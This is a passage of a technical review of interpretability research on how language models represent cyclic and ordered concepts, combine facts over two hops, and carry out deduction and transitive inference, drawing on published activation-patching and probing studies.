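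Individual activations also fit this account. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word it followed, whether that was "plane" or "egg".

The toy model leaves out how real heads transform what they copy and how later layers transform it again. It also doesn't explain why the geometry takes hundreds of tokens to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Averaging over more text can't be the reason, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens.

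### Removing the geometry

The model could still use the geometry even if copying produces it. jackransome's blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* tested this on the same grid by removing three directions that contained most of the geometry. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions gave 89.7%.

Removing both the top two previous-token heads and these directions caused a loss roughly equal to the sum of the losses from removing each alone. If the directions mattered only through those two heads, removing both should have done little more harm than removing the heads alone. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. jackransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads help the model,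 not just a side effect.

This is good evidence that the model uses information in those directions, but weaker evidence that it uses them as a map. The directions also help distinguish one word from another and, under the mixing account, carry information about the previous word, so removing them could disrupt copying even if the model never uses the overall arrangement.

The directions also depended heavily on the prompt. Different walks gave similar directions when the words kept their places, but almost unrelated ones when the same words were put in new places. We would expect this from mixing, because it makes a word's activation depend on which neighbours the word has. The ordinary weekday ring, by contrast, keeps nearly the same orientation across texts.

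### A ring and a grid over the same words

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying isn't the whole explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a ring of 16 words. The PCA plot showed only part of a ring at 200 tokens and a clear ring at 1,400.

Their energy measure, which is lower when neighbours are closer together, doesn't show the same improvement. It rose from 0.785 for short prompts to 0.828 (± 0.076) at 1,400 tokens. With their normalisation, 16 equidistant vectors would score 1.07 and a perfect ring 0.08. The ring in the plot therefore seems to account for only a small part of the differences between the words.

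The researchers then combined a ring and a 4-by-4 grid over the same 16 words, drawing each 100-token stretch from one or the other. They report that with an even mixture, the activations contained both structures in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying would instead produce a single blend of the two.

The argument would be stronger if the researchers had measured the angles, which they list as a next step. PCA components are always at right angles to one another, and the published plots draw the links of the ring and the grid over the same projections. The researchers do not report applying the neighbour-mixing calculation to the combined walks, which would show whether mixing also makes both structures visible.

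They also found that the model needed less text to learn the ring than the grid, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures. But a model that was copying would also need less text for the ring, because the ring has 16 links to observe and the grid has 24.

Their causal tests used two prompts that ended at the same word, one from a walk on the ring and the other from a walk on the grid. They patched the final activation from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the word's neighbours in the structure the activation came from.

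| Layer | Share of the preference transferred | Preference for links missing from the patched prompt (in logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60% | −2.8 |
| 26 | 86% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 99% | 2.0 |

The high percentages are unsurprising, because by layer 30 of 32 the final activation has nearly become the model's answer. The last column would be more informative if its links were missing from both prompts, since the model couldn't then have copied them. But only the patched prompt lacked them. The other prompt could have contained them many times, as a walk of 1,400 tokens crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times on average. The model could have copied the answer in that run, and the patch would have transferred it to the patched run.

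Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model by adding five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to its activations on new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length. The model therefore seems to have a general direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt and affects its predictions. Copying individual pairs is less able to explain this result, but steering worked much less well for links that were missing from the prompt.

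These tests show that the final activation controls the prediction, but they don't rule out copying as its source. The researchers conclude that the model probably uses copying and a representation of the whole structure in parallel. Leaving one link out of every prompt would be a stricter test on a grid, where the surrounding links suggest the missing one. This test wouldn't work on a ring, because the remaining links form an open chain and nothing in the prompt indicates that it closes.

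### Questions that need more than copying

A model that can use an invented order should be able to name the word two steps after "apple", even if the two words never appear side by side. Copying whatever followed "apple" would give the wrong answer.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lines and grids, but not rings, in OLMo 2 13B and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt began with a long walk through the line or grid, or a list of neighbouring pairs. Several examples of a rule followed, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the model then had to apply the rule to a new word.

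The models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid and generally struggled elsewhere, even though their activations reflected the layout. They usually did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, with some above 75% on the smaller grid, so they could often learn the rule from examples but had trouble applying it to a layout they had to infer. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "largely inert". Stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

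Solved examples in the prompt can reduce this failure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the word two steps to the right, and put up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, with the words in different places, so the model couldn't reuse an earlier answer. Performance improved on all five layouts in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

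A probe could read the layout equally well with and without solved examples in the prompt, but from different directions in the activations. When the researchers removed those directions, performance fell more than when they removed random ones, and the gap was larger when the prompt included solved examples. The examples therefore seem to help the model use the layout, not represent it better. The comparison with random directions can't rule out that the removed directions also carried other information the task requires.

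One of the five layouts is a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, so each row is a ring of four words. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a multi-step question on an invented ring, but it is easy because two steps right and two steps left on a ring of four lead to the same word. The model can therefore answer without distinguishing left from right.

None of these studies tests a model on multi-step questions about a single, longer ring. They also don't fine-tune a model on successor facts about an invented cycle, such as "the day after Fig is Onion", to see whether a ring forms and helps the model answer multi-step questions. We therefore don't know whether a language model can count around a ring it has only just learned.

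## Does knowing each relation let a model combine them?

A model that can recall each relation separately can't reliably combine them. It may correctly name Martin Scorsese as the director of *Cape Fear* and give his birth year, yet answer incorrectly when asked what year the film's director was born. When a model succeeds, it seems to compute the intermediate answer on some tasks but shows no sign of doing so on others.

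Counting months repeats a single relation, so a model can replace all the steps with one addition. Addition can't take it from a film to its director and then to a year, so it has to retrieve two facts in the right order or learn the combined answer directly.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, when they found it in GPT-3 models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it in newer models on 18 two-hop tasks. Some tasks combine facts, such as finding a landmark's country and then that country's capital. Others combine operations, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, but no description of the task.

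The gap is the share of examples in which the model gets x → g(f(x)) wrong, out of those in which it gets both hops, x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)), right. The percentages below count only examples where the model got both hops right. If it got both hops right in 100 examples and combined them correctly in 60, the gap would be 40%.

| Model | Gap on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405B | 39% |
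| OLMo 2, 1B | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 18% |

Larger models have smaller gaps, but Llama 3's gap didn't shrink from 70 to 405 billion parameters. Across the full set of tasks, the gap in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100%. How often this model knew both hops of a task didn't predict how often it also solved the combination (r² = 0.00).

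The prompts may cause part of the gap. A model that sees only film titles and years has to guess that the years are the directors' birth years, which is harder than guessing either relation alone. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

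### Two routes to the same answer

To find out how the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 gets its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. This method converts the residual stream at a middle layer into scores for the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after the last layer. They then ranked the vocabulary by score and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer, which is 1 if the answer comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and close to 0 if it is far down the list.

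Two of their tasks show the contrast:

| Input | f(x) | g(f(x)) | What the logit lens finds on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| bogus | authentic | auténtico | The English antonym, then the Spanish word |
| Cape Fear | Martin Scorsese | 1942 | The year, with no sign of the director |

A clear intermediate answer appeared in nearly every example of the antonym task, almost none of the film task, and some but not all examples of adding 100 and doubling. Across all tasks, 82% of examples had a peak reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so few cases were borderline.

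The intermediate answer, f(x), also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong, so computing f(x) is not enough to produce g(f(x)). Tasks with a clear intermediate answer did not have much higher accuracy either (r² = 0.22).

The direct route is harder to establish because the logit lens can miss information. It tests for the first token of the director's name, but the model might represent Scorsese in a form that doesn't favour the word "Martin". A second decoding method gave similar results, but it also tests for a token.

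Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the model uses the intermediate answer. They took an activation from a prompt asking for the German translation of one word's antonym and patched it into a prompt asking for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score of the Spanish word for the patched-in antonym rose by 0.20. This suggests that the antonym in the activation affects the answer. But the score of the corresponding German word rose by 0.24, so the patch also carried information about the German answer or task.

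*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the idea that models complete one hop after another. It decodes activations by inserting them into a second prompt, which has the model put their content into words. On three-hop questions that GPT-J answered correctly, this method found the final answer at the last token from about layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate answers only from layers 10 and 11. However, processing the second prompt might help the model work out the final answer, so finding it at an early layer doesn't prove that the model had already computed it by then.

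### When the direct route appears

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model takes the direct route when the whole task amounts to a translation in the geometric sense, a shift by one fixed vector v:

embedding of x + v ≈ output vector of g(f(x))

A model uses a token's output vector to score that token. For each task, researchers fitted the shift on 100 examples, then used cosine similarity to compare its results with the correct output vectors on the remaining examples. Tasks where the shift fitted better showed weaker traces of an intermediate answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). The average r² across five models was 0.66.

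A shift would lead from the embedding of "Cape Fear" towards the output vector for 1942 without the model first identifying Scorsese. No single shift fits the antonym task equally well, so the model would have to find "authentic" first when given "bogus".

This correlation covers at most 18 tasks, and it was weaker (r² = 0.30) when the researchers used the other decoding method to detect intermediate answers. A good fit also doesn't show that the shift gives the right answer. The output vectors for years probably resemble one another, so a shift that produces a vector near them could get a high cosine similarity without identifying 1942. The fit may therefore partly measure how similar a task's answers are.

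### Facts that work only as the first hop

The gap is easier to explain in networks trained on invented facts, because researchers know exactly which combinations the training data contained. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. They also trained it on many two-hop combinations built from 95% of the facts, so the network learned the other 5% only individually.

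After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training data but solved at most 9.2% of new combinations of the 95%. With roughly 50 times as much training, it solved nearly all of them, another case of grokking. After 2 million steps, it still could not combine the remaining 5%.

Wang and colleagues traced this failure to the order of the layers. For example, a network may learn that "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". To give the birth year of Barack's wife, it has to retrieve Michelle in its lower layers and then her birth year in its upper layers. If the birth year appeared in training only in prompts that begin with Michelle, the network has stored that fact in the lower layers, where the second hop can't use it. Training on combinations makes the network store a second copy in the upper layers, but only of the facts that appear as second hops.

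The same network design did generalise when comparing two entities, for example by age. The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* explains that the network retrieves the two ages in parallel. Neither lookup depends on the other, so both can use facts in the lower layers.

If this explanation is right, only the second hop should cause trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this by separating the four possible cases:

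| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Eventually perfect |
| Seen only singly | Seen in combinations | Improves later in training |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only singly | Near chance |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance |

They also examined the intermediate entity. Suppose two facts both lead to Michelle. If the network represents her the same way each time, patching her activation from one fact into a question based on the other should leave the answer unchanged. During training, these patches began to succeed more often at about the same time as accuracy rose on new combinations. Patches from facts seen only on their own improved later, along with accuracy in the second row of the table.

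The upper layers do different work for single-fact and two-hop questions. For single-fact questions, Zhang and colleagues predicted the final activation almost perfectly from layer 5 with a linear map, which suggests that the upper layers only convert an answer that is already there. The linear map did much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to retrieve a fact.

One remedy is to run the same layers twice, so that a fact stored there is available for either hop. An eight-layer network whose top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four generalised in all four cases. Wang and colleagues had already found, according to The Decoder, that sharing weights let their network combine the remaining 5%, though more slowly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tested longer chains and found that networks that repeat their layers could handle more hops than they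 had seen in training, although too many repetitions made their predictions worse.

Researchers now doubt that the long extra training is essential. In the 2024 experiments, how quickly the network generalised depended on the ratio of combinations to single facts. With 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished learning its training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that a network can form the two-stage circuit without grokking, and can grok without relying on that circuit.

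Pretrained models learn from far messier data, so they may not store facts as neatly by layer. Still, the explanation fits the smaller gaps in reasoning models. If a model writes "Michelle" before it answers, her name becomes an ordinary token, and the lower layers can look up her birth year.

### Inferring an interval and applying it

Cyclic concepts let researchers track an intermediate result that the prompt never states. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used prompts in which a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and the model has to complete "This is the same time as between May 13 and". If the months are A, B and C, the model has to find the interval B − A and add it to C, which gives July.

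The researchers tested seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on months, weekdays and musical notes, and also tested the two Llama models on hours. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first in 62% of prompts and in the top three in 85%. Picking three months at random would include the right one 25% of the time.

They ran all 1,728 combinations of A, B and C and split the last token's activation into parts by averaging:

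activation = mean + A + B + C + AB + BC + CA + ABC

The A part is the average over all prompts with the same A, minus the overall mean. The AB part is the joint effect of A and B that remains after subtracting the mean and the effects of each month alone. An interval can appear only in a part like this, because neither month alone determines it. The answer depends on all three months, so it can appear only in the ABC part.

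In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the AB part was arranged by the interval B − A. The ABC part had little structure until layers 17 and 18, where it became arranged by the answer. To find out which parts the model uses, Arora and colleagues intervened in several ways:

- **Removal:** Removing the AB part did most damage in layers 15 to 17. Removing the ABC part did great damage from layer 18 onwards.
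- **Isolation:** The mean and the AB part alone preserved performance until about layer 17. In later layers, the mean and the ABC part alone gave better answers than the unmodified model, perhaps because the other parts interfere.
- **Steering:** Changing the interval in the AB part moved the answer by the intended amount. Adding four months to the interval in the example would turn July into November.
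- **Dependence:** When the researchers removed the AB part at layer 15, the usual arrangement by answer didn't appear at layer 18.

The same order of events appeared in the other models and concepts, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. Removing the interval prevented the later answer from forming, which is stronger evidence for an intermediate step than the logit lens gives for film directors.

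The BC and CA parts were also neatly arranged by the intervals between their months, but removing them made little difference. Even a prompt that listed three months produced such arrangements, as we would expect if they come from word statistics. So a model can contain two similar geometric structures and use only one for the task.

The AB part also transferred between concepts. After it was removed from a prompt about months, inserting the AB part from a prompt about hours restored much of the lost accuracy. Months and clock hours both have twelve items, so the transfer could come from either a shared ring of twelve or ordinary number features.

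The results don't fit easily with the unreduced sums that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model at the same layer. Arora and colleagues measured intervals and answers modulo 12, so 14 and 2 count as the same answer. Unreduced sums would keep 14 and 2 apart and weaken the arrangement. The researchers note the shared layer but didn't test whether it also represents 14.

### Permutations and their two mechanisms

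Other relations combine within a closed set without forming a single cycle. A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects, and one permutation followed by another always gives a permutation of the same objects. The order in which permutations are applied can change the result, unlike the order of steps along the week. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

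In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the arrangement of a set of objects after each step in a sequence of up to 100 permutations. They used three objects, which have 6 permutations, or five, which have 120. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model.

A transformer has too few layers to follow the objects one step at a time through 100 permutations. It can instead combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight permutations need three rounds and 100 need seven. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm because it relies on the result being the same however the steps are grouped.

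Some models seemed to do this, while others first computed the parity of the arrangement, which is whether reaching it takes an odd or even number of swaps. A model can find the parity by counting the odd permutations in the sequence, without knowing where any object is. The parity rules out half the possible arrangements, and the model then combines permutations in groups to choose among the rest.

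| Evidence | Associative algorithm | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for parity | Succeeds only in the last layer, or not at all | Succeeds in early layers |
| Course of training | Parity and full arrangement improve together | Parity improves first |
| Sequences longer than in training | Both fail at the same length | The full arrangement fails before parity |

Patching supported the same division. In models that compute parity first, restoring part of the original run in the middle layers could recover the right arrangement up to its parity. The researchers caution that these results are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that the models follow it exactly.

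Even when both kinds of model were accurate on sequences of the trained length, those that used the associative algorithm generally did better on longer ones. Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity one if not. Training a model on parity beforehand made it more likely to compute parity first.

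This kind of grouping doesn't help with ordinary two-hop facts. A layer can combine two permutations into a third and use the same operation again in the next round, but to combine "director of" with "year of birth", the model would have to build a new table from films to years.

### Does learning structure improve reasoning?

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* that a model's grasp of sentence structure improves along with its performance on reasoning tasks. At successive stages of training in Pythia-410M, they measured the distance between the average last-layer activations for sentences such as "The scientist discovered the formula" and transformed versions such as "The formula was discovered by the scientist". The distance grew, rising sharply around step 64,000, and they related this to the model's scores on reasoning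 benchmarks.

The evidence linking structural information to reasoning is only correlational. Many things change as a model trains, and the distance could grow simply because activations become larger. The benchmark results are also weak support, since the model improved little on causal and physical reasoning. To show that structural information helps with reasoning, an experiment would have to change that information and test whether the benchmark scores change.

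The causal experiments in Llama 3 8B covered single sentence transformations, not reasoning. They set the outputs of attention heads and MLPs to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention heads for 35%.

In a separate test of composition, the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right but none of the new pairs of transformations. When given the result of the first transformation, it got 82.7% of familiar pairs right but only 4.9% of new ones. Exact matching may overstate the failure, because without that help the model also got no familiar pairs exactly right, even though 87% of its answers on familiar pairs and 46% on new pairs closely overlapped with the correct sentence.

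## What mechanisms carry out deduction, and does geometry play a part?

In the most closely studied models, attention heads carry out deduction by matching a term in one premise with the same term in another. Geometry matters more when a model compares items whose order it learned in training. The model represents those items along a line. No study seems to have linked a ring to success at deduction.

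### What a deductive test must exclude

A model can give the right conclusion without deducing it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, asked models to complete syllogisms such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are". A model could recall the answer, "mortal", from its training text, so they also used false premises. If all pilots are people and all people are blond, then all pilots are blond, however implausible that is. In other prompts they replaced the terms with letters, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", so that neither recall nor plausibility could help.

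Using letters as terms doesn't remove word overlap. The words "All A are" have already appeared, followed by B, so a model that copies will answer B. Kim and colleagues count an answer as correct only if C gets a higher probability than B, which rules out this kind of copying. But A and B each appear twice in the prompt and C only once, so a model could still succeed by picking the letter that appears once. A stricter test would include premises from which no such conclusion follows, such as "All A are B. All C are B."

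Plausibility is a real problem in practice. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when logic and intuition agreed. A 2026 competition on syllogisms therefore penalised models for being swayed by believability. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

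The content effect (CE) measures how much believability influences the answers. A model with 90% accuracy scores 90 if CE is 0 but about 53 if CE is 1.

### Chaining rules in a small model

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on a task that requires no factual recall. Each prompt contains five rules in random order, such as K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, and the model has to determine whether another rule follows from them. In this example, A→E follows through B, C and D. In half the prompts, the chain is broken, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The letters change from prompt to prompt, and there are about 469 billion possible prompts with a broken chain.

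The model learned to write out its steps before answering. For the example, it should write A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, and then 1 for "yes". It had two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs. The researchers trained it on 3,072 generated prompts and kept another 1,024 for validation. It got almost all of both sets right, where an answer counted only if every token was correct. Only about 20% of training runs reached this accuracy within 250 passes through the data, and the researchers analysed runs that did.

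The model solves the example as follows:

1. **Starting:** It copies A, the first letter of the rule in question.
2. **Completing a rule:** After writing "A→", it needs B. The first layer has already copied the first letter of each rule in the prompt to the position of the rule's second letter, so the position of B in "A→B" also contains A. The second layer searches for a position that contains A in this way, and retrieves B.
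3. **Chaining rules:** At the comma after "A→B", the second layer searches for a rule that starts with B. It writes B again, and the model completes the new rule as before.
4. **Deciding:** At the end, the second layer checks whether any rule in the written chain leads to E.

An induction head completes rules, and chaining uses a similar search. On 4,096 new prompts, the second layer's head gave the expected letter 99.2% of its attention when completing rules and 99.8% when chaining them. Maltoni and Ferrara only observed the model and didn't remove or patch anything, but a network with two heads and no MLPs has few other parts that could perform these tasks.

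In one training run, the model could write every chain correctly before it could use the chain to decide. At that stage, only 54.7% of its final yes-or-no answers were right.

This mechanism doesn't need the letters to be ordered along a line or a ring, because each step depends on whether two letters are the same.

### Horizontal and vertical reasoning

Maltoni and Ferrara call this *horizontal* reasoning because the model writes each intermediate result and then reads it back. In *vertical* reasoning, the model works through the steps in successive layers before it writes its first token.

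The task used to study vertical reasoning comes from a 2024 study by Brinkmann and colleagues. The prompt lists the links of a tree with 16 numbered nodes, and the model has to write the path from the root to a given leaf. At the first fork, it must already have determined which branch leads to the leaf. A six-layer model trained on 150,000 examples reached 99.9% accuracy.

The model works backwards. If the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, it starts from 9 and finds 5, 2, 8 and 4 in successive layers. Some paths have more steps than the model has layers, up to 15. For these, it finds several segments in parallel and joins them in the last layers, although researchers haven't worked out exactly how.

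A two-layer model reached only 54% on this task. When the researchers let it write the path from the leaf to the root, it reached 99.7%, because each step then depended only on the node it had just written.

Without written steps, the models failed to learn either task properly. On the rule task, even a six-layer model trained on 150,000 examples got nearly all the training prompts right but was close to guessing on new ones. In an earlier version of the task, prompts with a broken chain always contained one extra letter, and a small model scored better by counting the different letters instead of following the rules. On a yes-or-no version of the tree task, accuracy fell from 80–90% to 50–60% when the researchers removed a pattern in the node numbers.

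Written paths help with the tree task even though they don't tell the model how to choose the first branch. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the model first learned short paths and the nodes nearest the leaf, then harder cases. The written paths therefore seem to act as a series of easier exercises.

### The circuit for syllogisms

Pretrained models are harder to take apart. Kim and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, on syllogisms with letters. They describe four stages:

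1. Some early heads favour B, because "A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
2. Induction heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal at the position of C that lowers B's score.
4. Later heads carry this signal and C itself to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

To find the parts of the model that connect the premises, the researchers broke the chain by replacing the second B with an unrelated letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C." They then patched in activations from the intact prompt to see which ones restored the preference for C, and the layer-11 head stood out. In a second experiment, they replaced all the letters to trace how each term reaches the end of the prompt.

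Replacing the outputs of the circuit's heads with their averages weakened the preference for C. Keeping those heads intact and averaging all the others restored it fully. The circuit is therefore necessary and sufficient for this task, but the task is narrow. A mechanism that suppresses the repeated letter might also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", where C doesn't follow, but Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms. They describe the mechanism as error correction and note that it differs from applying logical rules.

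The model was also unreliable, with an accuracy of 67% on this form and between 4% and 84% across all 15 forms tested. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which accuracy was at least 60%.

With meaningful words, removing the circuit still hurt performance. The circuit alone recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Kim and colleagues suspected that other heads add knowledge about the words. To test this, they changed the subject, such as "men", which shouldn't affect the choice between "humans" and "mortal". This lowered the right answer's lead by an average of 0.66 logits with words and by almost nothing with letters. The effect with words varied widely.

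They found similar suppression in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Two small Qwen models also suppressed the middle term, but at the last token. Maltoni and Ferrara cite a 2025 study of larger Mistral and Gemma models, with up to 27 billion parameters, that found a comparable division between components. Separate groups retrieved rules, processed them and gave the answer.

Later work on plausibility does involve geometry, mostly to explain how deduction goes wrong. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found one direction that controls judgements of validity and another that controls judgements of plausibility in Qwen and Gemma models. The more similar the two directions were, the more strongly plausibility biased the model's judgements. Steering that separated them reduced the bias and improved accuracy. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant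 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses steering to weaken the influence of content.

### Inferring that a rule has changed

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, looked for a geometry that appears when models succeed at inference. In their reversal-learning task, a model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", and has to choose "left" or "right". The correct choice depends on a hidden context, which sometimes switches without warning, reversing the correct choice for every word.

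A model that infers the switch can change its answers for the other three words after seeing the new answer for one, while a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four. The researchers counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first of those three words, across all the switches in the session. The prompt never states that all the words reverse together, so the model has to learn this from earlier switches, which means the task isn't deduction in the strict sense.

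The study tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. 16.2% of the sessions showed inference, a much lower share than among human participants. Larger models did better.

To measure the geometry, Zeng and Wang sorted activations into eight conditions: two contexts, two responses and two levels of reward. They used two main measures:

- **Cross-condition generalisation:** They train a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart on three of the four conditions in each context, then test it on the remaining two. High accuracy means that the model represents the context in much the same way whatever the response and reward.
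- **Parallelism:** They pair each condition in one context with a condition in the other, and draw an arrow between them. The score is the average cosine similarity between the four arrows, using the pairing that gives the highest value. It is 1 if the arrows are parallel.

In a version that compared contexts across the invented words, generalisation was 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in those without, and parallelism was 0.50 and 0.41 respectively. The difference was clearest in the higher layers, while the words were almost perfectly distinguishable in both groups. Model size could explain part of the difference, since larger models showed inference more often and tended to represent the context more clearly.

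The researchers also fine-tuned the models in two ways. They trained one group to predict responses and rewards in new sequences from the task. They trained the other, without any language modelling, on an objective that made the arrows for context, response and reward more parallel.

| Fine-tuning | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first new word after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
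| Predicting task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |
| Geometric objective only | 43.2% | 63% |

The geometric objective worked best in the middle and higher layers and had little effect in the lower ones. This result is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of geometry. The objective used the true context and the correct response to sort the activations, so the models may have learned to identify the context and response as well as to arrange the activations. Training that taught the same information without making the arrows parallel would help separate the two effects.

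The shape here is a set of parallel directions. It has no cyclic order, so the experiment says nothing about rings.

### Placing items along a line

Transitive inference is the form of deduction most closely tied to order. If A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested them on pairs further apart. As the models learned to order the more distant pairs, the items' vectors moved onto a line. With 15 items, the correlation between position on the line and true rank was 0.96.

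Singh's explanation starts from a score s_i for each item. The model puts item i before item j if s_i is lower than s_j. To get neighbouring pairs right by a margin γ, it needs

s_(i+1) − s_i ≥ γ

Adding two of these inequalities gives s_(i+2) − s_i ≥ 2γ, so the model also gets the more distant pair right, by a larger margin, without training on it. Weight decay favours short vectors, and the shortest ones that satisfy the inequalities lie at equal intervals on a single line. With five items and a margin of 1, they sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

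The same inequalities have no solution for a cycle, because the differences around it add up to zero and so can't all be at least γ.

With further training, the line in Singh's models deteriorated and accuracy on distant pairs fell, and he reports results from the point where that accuracy peaked. He also examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, where size words and digits followed a line fairly well and months followed one much less well (a correlation of 0.41), as we would expect if months form a ring. He did not intervene on either kind of model.

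Whether a line forms depends on how the model learns the order. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training small attention-only transformers on neighbouring pairs from a list of seven items. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the models arranged pairs by their distance in the order and could compare items they had never seen together. When each prompt gave a new order, the models learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label, and they failed on distant pairs except those that included the first or last item.

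The failed models relied on induction heads, as Maltoni and Ferrara's successful ones did. An induction head can find one matching premise, but it needs some way to use the result in the next search, which written steps provide. Geerts and colleagues found that models could also compare distant items after first learning to fit linear relations in the prompt. These models' activations showed the line-like arrangement.

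### Reading a rank or following the premises

The two methods lead to opposite patterns of error. When a model places the items on a line, distant items are easier to compare, because a little noise can swap neighbours but rarely items at opposite ends. A model that follows the premises one by one has more chances to go wrong as the distance grows. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all six steps of a six-step chain succeed about 74% of the time.

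Russin, Kim and colleagues found both patterns in the same systems in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026). They asked language models about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about new ones, such as the heights of people described in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orders and fell with distance for new ones. Forty people showed the same reversal after learning one order and then being given new ones.

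In Qwen3-32B, erasing the direction that encodes a US state's population rank made the model worse at comparing states from memory, but didn't impair answers it reached by reasoning through premises in the prompt. Removing 32 attention heads that attend to those premises impaired the reasoning but not the comparisons from memory. Small transformers trained from scratch gave the same result.

This is the strongest causal evidence on geometry and transitive inference. The model uses the line when it already knows the order, and relies on attention to the premises when the order is new. But the experiment erased only the direction for the familiar order, so it can't rule out that the model builds a temporary line for the order in the prompt. Accuracy falls with distance, which makes such a line less likely.

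The two methods also compete. When the prompt reversed a familiar order, models that answered immediately often used the familiar order instead. Writing out more reasoning improved the answers in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

### Is there a link between rings and deduction?

None of these studies intervenes on a ring and measures the effect on deduction. Geerts and colleagues come closest. Their language models made more correct transitive inferences when prompted to imagine the items in a line than in a circle, especially when the premises contradicted what the models had learned in training. However, changing the prompt changes the instructions as well as any internal geometry, so this result doesn't show that a ring formed or that it impaired inference.

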